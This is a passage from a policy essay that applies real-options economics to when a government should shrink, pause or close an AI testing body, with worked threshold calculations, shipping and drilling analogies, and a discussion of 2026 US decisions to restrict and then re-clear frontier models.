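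Acemoglu and Lensman's model is harder to apply. In it, a single number sets both how soon a disaster would arrive and how fast society learns whether one is coming, because the only evidence is that no disaster has happened yet. A testing body tries to find the danger before the disaster, but raising that number to represent better testing would also bring the disaster forward. The model therefore cannot be used to estimate the value of a testing body.

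*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) covers a different uncertainty, about how productive safety research will be. In its model, safety knowledge reduces the danger from AI, but producing that knowledge uses the same computing power that companies use to develop more capable systems. A government deciding how long a pause should last would need to know whether the research was making progress, and a testing body could help to answer that question too.

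These findings do not show that officials should tighten restrictions whenever they expect to learn more. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption is weaker if AI is easy to withdraw, while Gans's case for faster adoption is weaker if it is hard to withdraw. An official would therefore have to judge how easily each use of AI could be withdrawn. Someone would also have to enforce any resulting limit, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set a speed limit and how to monitor it.

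## Setting the point and the steps at which to wind down

Keeping an oversight body open costs its budget each year, and each year without a resumption of AI progress makes it less likely that one is imminent. At some point, closing the body becomes the better choice. Economists have worked out when a firm should shut a loss-making plant, and an official can use the same reasoning for oversight capacity.

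### The exit threshold

Suppose that a body costs a fixed amount C each year and that its yearly benefit fluctuates without trend, so that the best guess of next year's benefit is always this year's. Closing it is free and permanent. An official who looked only at averages would close it as soon as the benefit fell below C. The option theory in Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book gives a lower threshold:

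benefit = C × b/(b − 1), where b = 1/2 − √(1/4 + 2r/s²)

The discount rate, r, is the percentage by which the official marks down gains and costs for each year of delay. The volatility, s, is the typical size of a year's change in the benefit, as a percentage of its current level. The number b describes how fast the value of being able to close later shrinks as the benefit rises. It is always negative, so b/(b − 1) is between 0 and 1 and the threshold is below the cost.

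The formula comes from writing the value of an open body as

benefit/r − C/r + A × benefit^b

The first two terms are what the body would be worth if it ran forever. The last term is the value of being able to stop, and A is a constant. At the threshold, the whole expression must equal the value of closing, which is zero. Its slope must also be zero, because otherwise the official could do better by closing slightly earlier or later. Solving these two conditions eliminates A and gives the rule.

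With a discount rate of 5%, the threshold falls quickly as volatility rises.

| Volatility (s) | b | Close when the yearly benefit falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.70 | 73% of cost |
| 20% | −1.16 | 54% of cost |
| 30% | −0.67 | 40% of cost |
| 50% | −0.31 | 23% of cost |

For UK AISI, whose budget is roughly $85 million a year, the threshold would be about $46 million of benefit a year at 20% volatility and about $20 million at 50%. A higher discount rate raises the threshold because the official gives less weight to a distant recovery. At 20% volatility, a rate of 10% instead of 5% puts the threshold at 64% of cost, or about $54 million a year.

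A simpler invented case shows why uncertainty lowers the threshold. A body costs 1 a year and brings a benefit of 0.6 this year. Next year the benefit will settle permanently at one of two equally likely levels. If the levels are 0.8 and 0.4, neither covers the cost, so the official should close the body now and avoid this year's loss of 0.4. If they are 1.1 and 0.1, the average is still 0.6, but at the higher level the body gains 0.1 a year for ever, which is worth 2 at a 5% discount rate. A half chance of that gain is worth 1, which is more than the 0.4 lost by waiting, so the official should wait. A wider spread raises the possible gain, while the official can still stop the loss by closing the body.

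### Which news matters

If the lower level in that case were 0 instead of 0.1, the average would fall but the decision would stay the same, because the official would close the body at either level. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980; journal version 1983) sets out a general rule based on this observation. A firm should make an irreversible investment only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that the next period's news will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the average size of that mistake.

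*Universal bad news principle and pricing of options on dividend-paying assets* credits the "bad news principle" to Bernanke's 1983 article, which is about firms that build plants. For those firms, the news that matters is bad news about returns. For an official, the irreversible act is closing the body, so the news that matters is that rapid AI progress has resumed. In the earlier worked example, the chance of that was 25% and the loss from having closed the body would have been 14. The expected loss is therefore 3.5, against a loss of 1 from delay. The 6 that the body would waste in a lasting plateau is left out because the official would have closed it by then.

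This narrows the argument that officials need to have. If everyone already agrees to close the body once a plateau is clear, its uselessness during a plateau has no bearing on whether to wait. A critic would have a real argument for closing now by showing that progress is unlikely to resume, or that the government could cope without the body if it did. Bernanke adds that the result holds whatever the decision-maker's attitude to risk. It does depend on news arriving soon.

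### When leaving and returning both cost money

A government can usually reopen a closed body at some cost. In 1989, Dixit studied the equivalent problem for firms. *Capacity adjustment decisions in the service industry under stochastic revenue* (Alizadeh, Strandenes and Thanopoulou, 2017) describes his model, in which an idle firm enters when the price rises to one level and an active firm leaves when the price falls to a lower one. Between the two levels, idle firms should stay idle and active firms should stay active. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that an effect outlasts its cause.

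The range can be wide even when restarting costs little. The next table applies Dixit's model to an oversight body, assuming a 5% discount rate, 20% volatility and no closure cost.

| Cost of reopening, in years of budget | Close when the benefit falls below | Reopen when it rises above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% of cost | 116% of cost |
| 1 | 76% of cost | 143% of cost |
| 3 | 69% of cost | 174% of cost |
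| Reopening impossible | 54% of cost | Never |

A restart cost of about five weeks' budget is enough to create a range of 29 percentage points. Two governments could therefore agree that a testing body's benefit roughly equals its cost and still be right to act differently, if one already has a body and the other would have to build one. An official can conclude little from comparing benefit with cost without also knowing whether the government already has a body.

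Firms behave roughly like this. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, notes that they stay in business through long periods of operating losses, and that the price can fall well below their running costs before they leave. An outsider can't easily tell such a firm from one that is merely stubborn, and will have much the same difficulty with an oversight body that survives a long lull.

Two results qualify the advice to hold on. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, confirms that the range tends to widen as sunk costs rise, but finds that the effect of volatility depends on the kind of process behind it. It also finds that established firms are more likely to leave when shocks last longer. If AI slowdowns tend to persist once they start, an official should close sooner than the table suggests. Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*,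 studied a firm paying for research with unpredictable results and found that it may be right to drop the project early, sometimes while expected profits are still positive. A testing body that spends much of its budget on speculative research is partly in that position, and those projects may be the first to cut.

### Why the formula fits AI badly

The threshold formula assumes that the benefit moves smoothly and in proportion to its current level. A benefit near zero can then hardly rise, so closing is optimal under the formula. But the benefit of AI oversight could jump within weeks if a company releases a model with a new dangerous ability. *Irreversible Decisions and Record-Setting News Principles* (Boyarchenko, 2004) extends the theory to a broader family of random processes, which can include jumps, and states the decision rules in terms of record highs and lows. For a closure, the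 highs matter, because a new high would make the official regret it.

A simpler rule for jumps can be shown with the same invented figures. During a lull, an oversight body brings no benefit and costs 1 a year. If progress resumes while the government still has the body, the net gain is 14. Keeping it for another year is worthwhile if the chance that progress resumes in that year is above 1/14, or about 7%. At a chance of 10%, the government would keep the body under the jump rule but close it under the smooth formula.

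The chance that progress will resume falls as the quiet continues. The earlier assumptions were a 25% chance that the slowdown is temporary and, if it is, a 30% chance of an obvious advance each quarter. Under these assumptions, progress has a 19% chance of resuming in the first year, 5.6% in the second if the first is quiet, and 1.4% in the third if the first two are quiet. An official who could never reopen the body should keep it for one year, then close it if progress has not resumed. If the net gain were 34 instead of 14, they should keep it for two. More than doubling the stakes justifies only one more year because, in this example, quiet quarters are strong evidence that the slowdown is not temporary. If a temporary slowdown produced an obvious advance in only 10% of quarters, the higher stakes would justify three or four years.

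The official also cannot observe the benefit. A shipowner can look up today's freight rate, but nobody sees the cyberattack that a test prevented, so there is no record to use in estimating the benefit's volatility. The formula is therefore most useful for showing that a benefit somewhat below cost is a poor reason to close. It can't determine whether the right threshold is half the budget or a quarter of it.

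### What shipowners do

In a bad market, cargo ship owners have an option between running at a loss and leaving the business. They can lay a ship up, which means parking it with a few watchkeepers and sealed equipment until freight rates recover.

In a 1968 model that Alizadeh and colleagues summarise, Jan Mossin found the revenue levels at which an owner should lay up a ship and bring it back. They lie on either side of the running cost minus the cost of keeping the ship laid up. If an oversight body costs 10 million a year to run and 2 million a year to keep dormant, an official deciding whether to pause it should measure its annual benefit against 8 million, since pausing saves only that much. The distance between the two levels grows with the cube root of the combined cost of stopping and restarting, so if that cost is eight times as high, the distance only doubles.

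Dixit and Pindyck added scrapping as a third choice. In their model, a higher restart cost makes owners slower to lay a ship up but quicker to scrap one that is already idle. When freight rates are very stable, owners may scrap a ship without laying it up first, because a large recovery in rates is too unlikely to justify the upkeep. Pausing an oversight body likewise makes sense only while there is a fair chance of needing it again, and makes little sense if restarting it would be nearly as hard as building a new one.

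Offshore drilling companies can pause a rig by "warm stacking" or "cold stacking" it. Warm stacking keeps the full crew available at short notice and often costs nearly as much as normal operation, according to the law firm HFW. In cold stacking, the company lays off or transfers all but a skeleton crew, and restarting takes much longer. The trade magazine E&P reports that warm stacking costs about ten times as much as cold stacking, but that most companies chose it because they feared the delays and damage of a cold restart.

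On money alone, cold stacking would have been the better choice. One operator in the Gulf of Mexico told the trade magazine WorkBoat that cold stacking a higher-specification supply vessel saves about $4.5 million a year, and some estimates put a restart at $1 million. At those figures, the savings would cover the restart in under three months. WorkBoat calls the loss of experienced crew the biggest problem, because people who have been through two or three rounds of layoffs are reluctant to return once they have a satisfying job ashore.

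A plan agreed in advance can speed up a restart. Upstream Technology's *Stacked With Care* (2016) quotes a specialist who says that without an approved plan, it can take one to three months just to survey an idle drilling rig and bring it back. Even with a plan, restarts can come too late for a sudden recovery in demand. Forestieri argues in *Cold-stacked or dead-stacked* that reactivating long-idle rigs is not a viable way to meet demand in the short term.

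### Partial wind-downs compared

A government has similar intermediate choices. It can keep a small core of testers who cover the most serious dangers. It can dismiss the team but keep a reserve list, much like the "reserve corps" of private-sector experts that Winter and Bullock propose for emergencies, though they want it in addition to permanent staff. It can keep its information powers while lifting restrictions. Or it can pause the body like a laid-up ship, with a caretaker team, testing agreements still in force, money set aside and a list of former staff.

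The costs and times below are invented. They build on the earlier example of a rebuild that takes 17 months.

| Option | Yearly cost, in budgets | Months to rebuild | What the government gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole body | 1 | 0 | The money |
| Small core | 0.3 | 14 | Breadth, and any spare staff for a surge |
| Pause with a restart plan | 0.15 | 6 | All new tests during the pause, and some staff |
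| Information powers only | 0.1 | 17 | Any means of checking what companies report |
| Reserve list only | 0.05 | 14 | Tests, agreements and the habit of working together |
| Full closure | 0 | 17 | All of these |

In this example, a reserve list cuts hiring from eight months to three but saves only three months in total, because the access negotiations still take five. It would save more if the agreements had stayed in force. The paused body is fastest because it already has its money and agreements, which leaves three months of hiring and three of tests. A reserve list also has a weakness that the table leaves out. Many of the people on it would be working for AI companies by the time the government called, and some would have a financial interest in the test results.

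Information powers don't speed up hiring, but regular reports could let the government notice renewed progress sooner. Reporting costs companies little, and whistleblower protections cost even less because, as Winter and Bullock point out, they require companies to do almost nothing. But Winter and Bullock also argue that agencies learn to collect and analyse such information by doing it, so a government that let reports pile up unread would lose that skill even though it still had the record.

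Suppose the government takes four months to notice that progress has resumed, or one if it receives reports, and two more to decide to rebuild. Each month without a body loses twice the average monthly benefit, since new abilities may do most harm early. Keeping only the core loses 40% as much as having no body, because the core does the most valuable work first. The next table adds each option's yearly cost to its average loss from a late response, using the falling chances of 19%, 5.6% and 1.4%, but leaves out the money spent on rebuilding.

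| Option | First quiet year | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole body | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Small core | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Pause with a restart plan | 1.04 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Information powers only | 1.58 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Reserve list only | 1.53 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Full closure | 1.70 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The cheapest course is to shrink oversight to a core in the first year, pause it in the second and close it in the third. Several of the cost differences between options are too small to trust, and a real core with too little to do might lose skills faster than assumed here. The order of the steps is more dependable than their dates. Full closure is the worst choice in the first year and the best in the third, so an official torn between keeping everything and closing everything should usually do neither at first. Each step also keeps the next one available, whereas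 a government that closes at once has to pay to reverse the decision.

Fixed review dates, perhaps once a year, stop a pause from becoming a closure that nobody decided on. A government can also write automatic triggers in advance, as Winter and Bullock suggest for rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs. A restart trigger might be a serious incident or a new model that passes a named hacking test. Because of hysteresis, the triggers for shrinking and restarting should be set some distance apart. Otherwise, a small change in one index could trip both, and the body would keep losing staff and hiring replacements. Winter and Bullock also warn that fixed thresholds soon become obsolete, so an agency should be able to update the triggers without a new law.

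### When oversight could end

Winter and Bullock would consider most of their programme unnecessary once AI progress had levelled off and transformative systems were clearly not in prospect. A plateau alone would not meet this condition.

Their first assumption covers the next ten years, so a few flat quarters cannot meet the other part. In the invented example, ten quiet quarters would bring the chance that the slowdown is temporary below 1%. If a temporary lull had only a 10% chance of producing an obvious advance each quarter, this would take 34 quarters, or eight and a half years. Neither figure allows for a breakthrough that starts a new period of progress after a real plateau.

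How certain one must be before closing oversight depends on the stakes. Winter and Bullock would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money, so a 5% chance of transformative AI would not be low enough for them to close. An official who thinks oversight is worth about twenty annual budgets if progress resumes could close much earlier, even if the official and Winter and Bullock read the evidence the same way.

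Convincing evidence of a plateau would have to include several years of flat results on tests that the best models were still far from passing. Gains from reinforcement learning, as well as from larger pre-training runs, would have to run out. The companies' unreleased models would also have to show no improvement. If the companies stopped increasing their spending on training, that would be further evidence, since they see their own results first, though they might also stop because they were short of money.

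Even that might not be enough, because Winter and Bullock define transformative AI by its effect on society. Existing models could change the economy profoundly as more people learned to use them, without the models getting any better. Models could also already be dangerous when they reach the plateau, in which case some testing would remain useful for as long as people used them. A government in that position might sensibly stop preparing for much stronger systems but keep the staff who test current ones for hacking.

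Evidence on unreleased models is the hardest to get from outside. METR's study of Anthropic showed that outsiders depend on what a company lets them see and publish. A government that plans to close its oversight capacity on this condition therefore needs access to the companies' internal results, and someone who can interpret them, until it decides.

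## Checking that the capacity kept would be used, and used well

The worked example valued oversight capacity at 20 if rapid AI progress resumed, assuming somebody would act on what the testers found. A government can pay for a skilled testing body through a long slowdown and still ignore its reports when progress picks up, or decide before the reports arrive. The money spent on the body would then have been wasted.

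### When a decision counts as a real option

The management scholars Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, worried that firms had begun to call almost any series of investments an option. They start from an ordinary share option, which fits the theory because the holder cannot change what the share is worth, and the share's market price is public, so it is obvious when to exercise the option. The further an investment departs from these conditions, the less the theory applies.

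They also argue that flexibility comes from being able to stop. Paying in instalments does not create it, because a project nobody will stop costs the same in the end. A firm that wants an option therefore has to decide at the start what the project is for and which results would lead it to stop.

This is hard because failure can never be proved. A product that nobody buys in one market might sell in another, and a technology that misses its deadline might work next year. Most projects also have no expiry date. Executives who oversee many projects are "holding the option", while managers of a single project are "being the option", and their careers may depend on its survival. One firm kept granting reprieves to a "death row" of projects it had formally decided to end.

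An oversight body meets these conditions only in part. It has little control over the pace of AI progress, which determines whether it is valuable or useless. But it has no market price, and some of the evidence about whether it is still needed comes from its own tests. A tester who finds no dangerous ability can always suspect that a better test would find one, and may be right. The minister holds the option to keep or close the body, but the director runs the body that would be closed, so someone other than the director should judge whether the time has come to close it.

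Other scholars thought this definition much too narrow. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, argued that an investment has option value if it creates future choices and gives the firm privileged access to them. Rules fixed at the start can't reflect what the firm learns later. Adner and Levinthal (2004) replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* that the critics had treated a real trade-off as a mere problem of implementation. Loosening the stopping rules saves some useful discoveries but makes it harder to stop.

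For an oversight body, the trade-off seems manageable. A team set up to test whether AI helps with chemical weapons should be free to test whether it helps with hacking instead, if the danger appears there. The minister could approve the switch and set a new closing condition at the same time, so the body can change its work without escaping review.

### How often the findings must be used

Suppose that if progress resumes, somebody acts on the body's findings with probability *q*. The capacity is worth 20 if they do and nothing if they don't, or 20*q* on average. The other invented figures stay the same, with a 25% chance that progress resumes, a cost of 1 this year and a further 6 if the official keeps the body after that. The value of keeping it is

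25% × (20*q* − 6) − 1 = 5*q* − 2.5

This is above zero only if *q* is above one half. Each extra 0.1 of *q* is worth half a year's budget, so raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.7 would be worth a full year's budget.

A *q* above one half is hard to reach because several things have to go right. If there is an 80% chance that the results arrive in time, an 80% chance that the person in charge then acts, and an 80% chance that the action works, *q* is only 0.51. Unreliable evidence about AI progress raises the threshold. If the evidence is right 80% of the time, *q* has to be above about 0.78.

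The threshold for *q* is lower if the official will soon learn whether the government would listen, perhaps because an election is due. They can then close the body next year if the new leaders have no interest in it, so keeping it for now is worthwhile if *q* is above about 0.29.

The earlier calculations also assumed that the government would close the body if progress did not resume. Adner and Levinthal's "death row" is a reason to doubt that. In the next table, *c* is the chance that the government would close the body in that case. If it keeps the body open instead, it spends the 6 for nothing.

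| Chance that findings are used (*q*) | Value if closure is certain (*c* = 1) | Value if *c* = 0.8 | Value if *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.35 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.9 | −2.25 |

A government that is moderately bad at both using the body and closing it should close it now, if it can manage to.

A developer can also act on testers' findings, and can fix a flaw before anyone in government hears of it. If the government would act on 30% of important findings and the developer, independently, on 40%, the chance that at least one of them acts on an important finding is 58%, which is enough.

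### What moved the American decisions of 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, would need a licence to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two of the world's most capable AI models. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026).

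A researcher at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive warned officials about it (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

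The government's own testers seem to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer describes the US testing centre as "only peripherally involved", though its director reportedly heard about the model's technical abilities and his staff appear to have tested it days before it went offline. The decision came out of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his former AI czar David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

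The centre may have had more influence on the reopening. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions (National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

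Anthropic has an obvious interest in reporting this, but if it is accurate, the centre's testers thought well of the same safeguards whose weakness had alarmed the government. They may have reached that view only after the shutdown.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process. After the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office raised concerns, the government asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of customers, whom officials would approve case by case. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026) attributes this to The Information. In July the Commerce Department cleared a wide release, ending a preview limited to about 20 partners. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that weeks of government testing came first. The tests may well have influenced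 the clearance, but Transformer thinks the centre was peripheral here too.

Three models in one summer are far too few to estimate *q*, and much of the evidence is second-hand. Still, these cases suggest that the government was willing to act, and that its testers' findings were not the main reason it did. An official would have trouble using this evidence to defend a *q* above one half for decisions to restrict a model.

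The Amazon warning was disputed. Anthropic said that other models already on the market behaved in the same way, and a security researcher who had seen the work called it defensive research, according to Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Testers could have checked a claim like that before two models were taken offline worldwide. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that the government failed to use the centre than that it can rely on companies' warnings and do without testers.

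### The British record

UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but the developers of all three models published vulnerabilities it had found, which shows that they at least took the findings seriously. Transformer does not report which of the flaws they fixed, so it is less clear that they acted on the findings.

The institute also has better connections inside government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. These links should raise the chance that a warning reaches someone who can act on it, though they do not guarantee that the prime minister will be persuaded.

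The two bodies differ in more than money. The American bill to make the centre permanent would not require anyone to consider the centre's findings. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the centre license independent auditors and require the leading companies to hire one, but the companies could still ignore the auditors' recommendations.

A cheaper remedy might be a rule that officials must obtain the centre's written assessment before they restrict or clear a model, and give reasons if they depart from it. Officials could still overrule the testers, but they could not decide without consulting them. Later officials could also use the written record to estimate *q*.

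### The worry that capacity will be misused

Winter and Bullock take up the objection that regulators given this capacity would use it too readily. They admit that they can't rule out abuse, but think it short-sighted to prevent overregulation by crippling regulators. Their safeguard is oversight by elected politicians in Congress and the White House in the US, and in the European Parliament in the EU. They add that testing, hiring and reporting are not weighty powers that lend themselves to abuse.

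The reply is fair about testing. The letter to Anthropic relied on existing export-control law, and the government sent it without involving its testers, so a weaker testing centre would not have prevented it. But the safeguard looks weak when the White House, one of the overseers Winter and Bullock name, is a main source of the pressure for drastic action. Their essay appeared in April 2026, two months before the letter.

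Testing can also restrict access to a model without anyone passing a rule. While the government examined GPT-5.6, officials decided which customers could have it. Hoefer makes a related point about the Anthropic letter, which the government never published. Each such decision sets a precedent, and the precedents can add up to a framework before anyone has debated it.

Winter and Bullock also consider whether flexible rules weaken democratic control. An agency can update a rule faster than Congress can amend a law, but the public and its representatives have less say. Winter and Bullock reply that governments have to strike a balance, and that an unprepared government is more likely to do something very undemocratic, such as starting a secret state-run AI project in a panic. This leaves open who decides when it is time to regulate. Automatic triggers for restarting a paused oversight body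 raise the same problem if an agency can rewrite them alone. Requiring the agency to publish each change before it takes effect would help.

They take most seriously the objection that a government could use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish its opponents, and for that reason they don't propose wider emergency powers. They cite the contract dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries against a domestic company. They also suggest a law under which officials could use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

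That law would limit what officials do with their own AI systems, but it would not stop them from using what they learn about a company's unreleased models to favour one firm over another. Winter and Bullock judge it quite unlikely that a government's skill at testing would lead to bad outcomes. They give no argument for this claim, which is the part of their case that an official most needs to check.

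The risk of misuse can go into the same sum. Suppose that keeping the body adds a chance *m* of a mistaken restriction that costs the country 20. Keeping it is then worth 2.5 − 20*m*, and misuse cancels the gain if *m* reaches 12.5%. If the findings would be used only three times in four, this break-even point falls to about 6%. *m* could also be negative, if good testers persuade a government not to impose restrictions it otherwise would have.

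### Reporting to the White House

The centre's informal reporting line to the White House, which the Associated Press described in November, could raise both *q* and *m*. The main decisions of the summer were made around the president, so testers who report there are more likely to be present for such decisions, but they would also be easier to pressure. Critics in the AP story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), worry about politicized decisions on subjects from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and about deference to the tech industry.

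The story compares the centre with the government's car-safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets standards. Publication makes it hard to hide a bad result. The centre has published no recent tests of American models, so an outsider could not tell whether its advice had changed after the move. The administration has asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" without saying how it will monitor them. The centre could do that monitoring.

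Closeness to the White House would be less of a problem if the centre published its main findings on a fixed schedule, leaving out details that would help attackers. If the centre does not publish them, the official should assume that the move raises *m* as well as *q*.

### Citing uncertainty for ever

Quasi-option value is a reason to wait for evidence. People can misuse it to wait whatever the evidence is.

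In a policy paper, this usually shows as a recommendation to keep the body "while uncertainty remains", with no date or closing condition. An incident counts as proof of danger, and a quiet year counts as a sign that the danger is hidden. The paper's probabilities also stay the same. On the earlier invented figures, a 25% chance that a slowdown is temporary should fall to about 2% after two quiet years, so a paper that still uses 25% leaves out the evidence the government was told to wait for.

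The paper's writers should say which result, by which date, would lead them to close the body. If none would, the prospect of learning adds nothing, and they have to justify the body on its ordinary benefits. In the base example, running the body for all seven years whatever happens is worth −2.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, an investor's model of how firms should adopt AI, Tewari (2026) calls the missing element "exercise discipline". A firm that runs a trial should be able to name what would lead it to adopt the technology fully and what would lead it to stop. Otherwise the trial can become a permanent cost. McGrath and her colleagues' objection still applies, since people may learn that their original condition was a bad one. They can change it, but they should do so before the results arrive and explain why.

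Opponents of regulation can misuse the theory in the same way. Someone who has argued for years that it is too early for AI rules should be able to say what evidence would justify adopting them.

### Arguing from vast stakes

The other misuse is to claim that the stakes are so high that almost any spending is justified. Winter and Bullock come close to this when they write that a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would be justified "a thousand times over". That would require the other 5% to bring a benefit 20,000 times the cost, or about $1.7 trillion for one year of UK AISI's budget. Perhaps a good testing body could be worth that much in the right crisis, but the argument needs to include an explanation of how.

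Extra spending eventually stops being useful, even when the stakes are high. In the earlier example where a body does its most valuable work first, an official who expected good evidence would keep 75% of it. If the benefit were a hundred times larger, they would keep 99.75%, but they would not want a body a hundred times the size, because it would run out of useful tests before then.

When the stakes are vast, mistakes also do more harm. If a measure has a 5% chance of improving the outcome and a 5% chance of worsening it by the same amount, it is worth nothing on average, however important the outcome is. Winter and Bullock use similar reasoning against people who want strict precautions because AI could be catastrophic, replying that the benefits of AI might be just as vast and that restrictions might not reduce the danger. Spending on capacity might also fail to reduce the danger.

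They do warn governments against counterproductive measures. But identifying these measures requires the kind of estimate that the claim about stakes seems to make unnecessary.

A policy paper that makes this mistake will usually give a large figure for the harm AI could do but no estimate of how much the proposal would reduce it. It will also set no upper limit on the budget. The official can ask the writers to name a proposal with the same stakes that they would refuse to fund, and to explain why. A good answer will have to compare how much difference each proposal makes, and the official can then apply the same standard to the body the writers want to keep.
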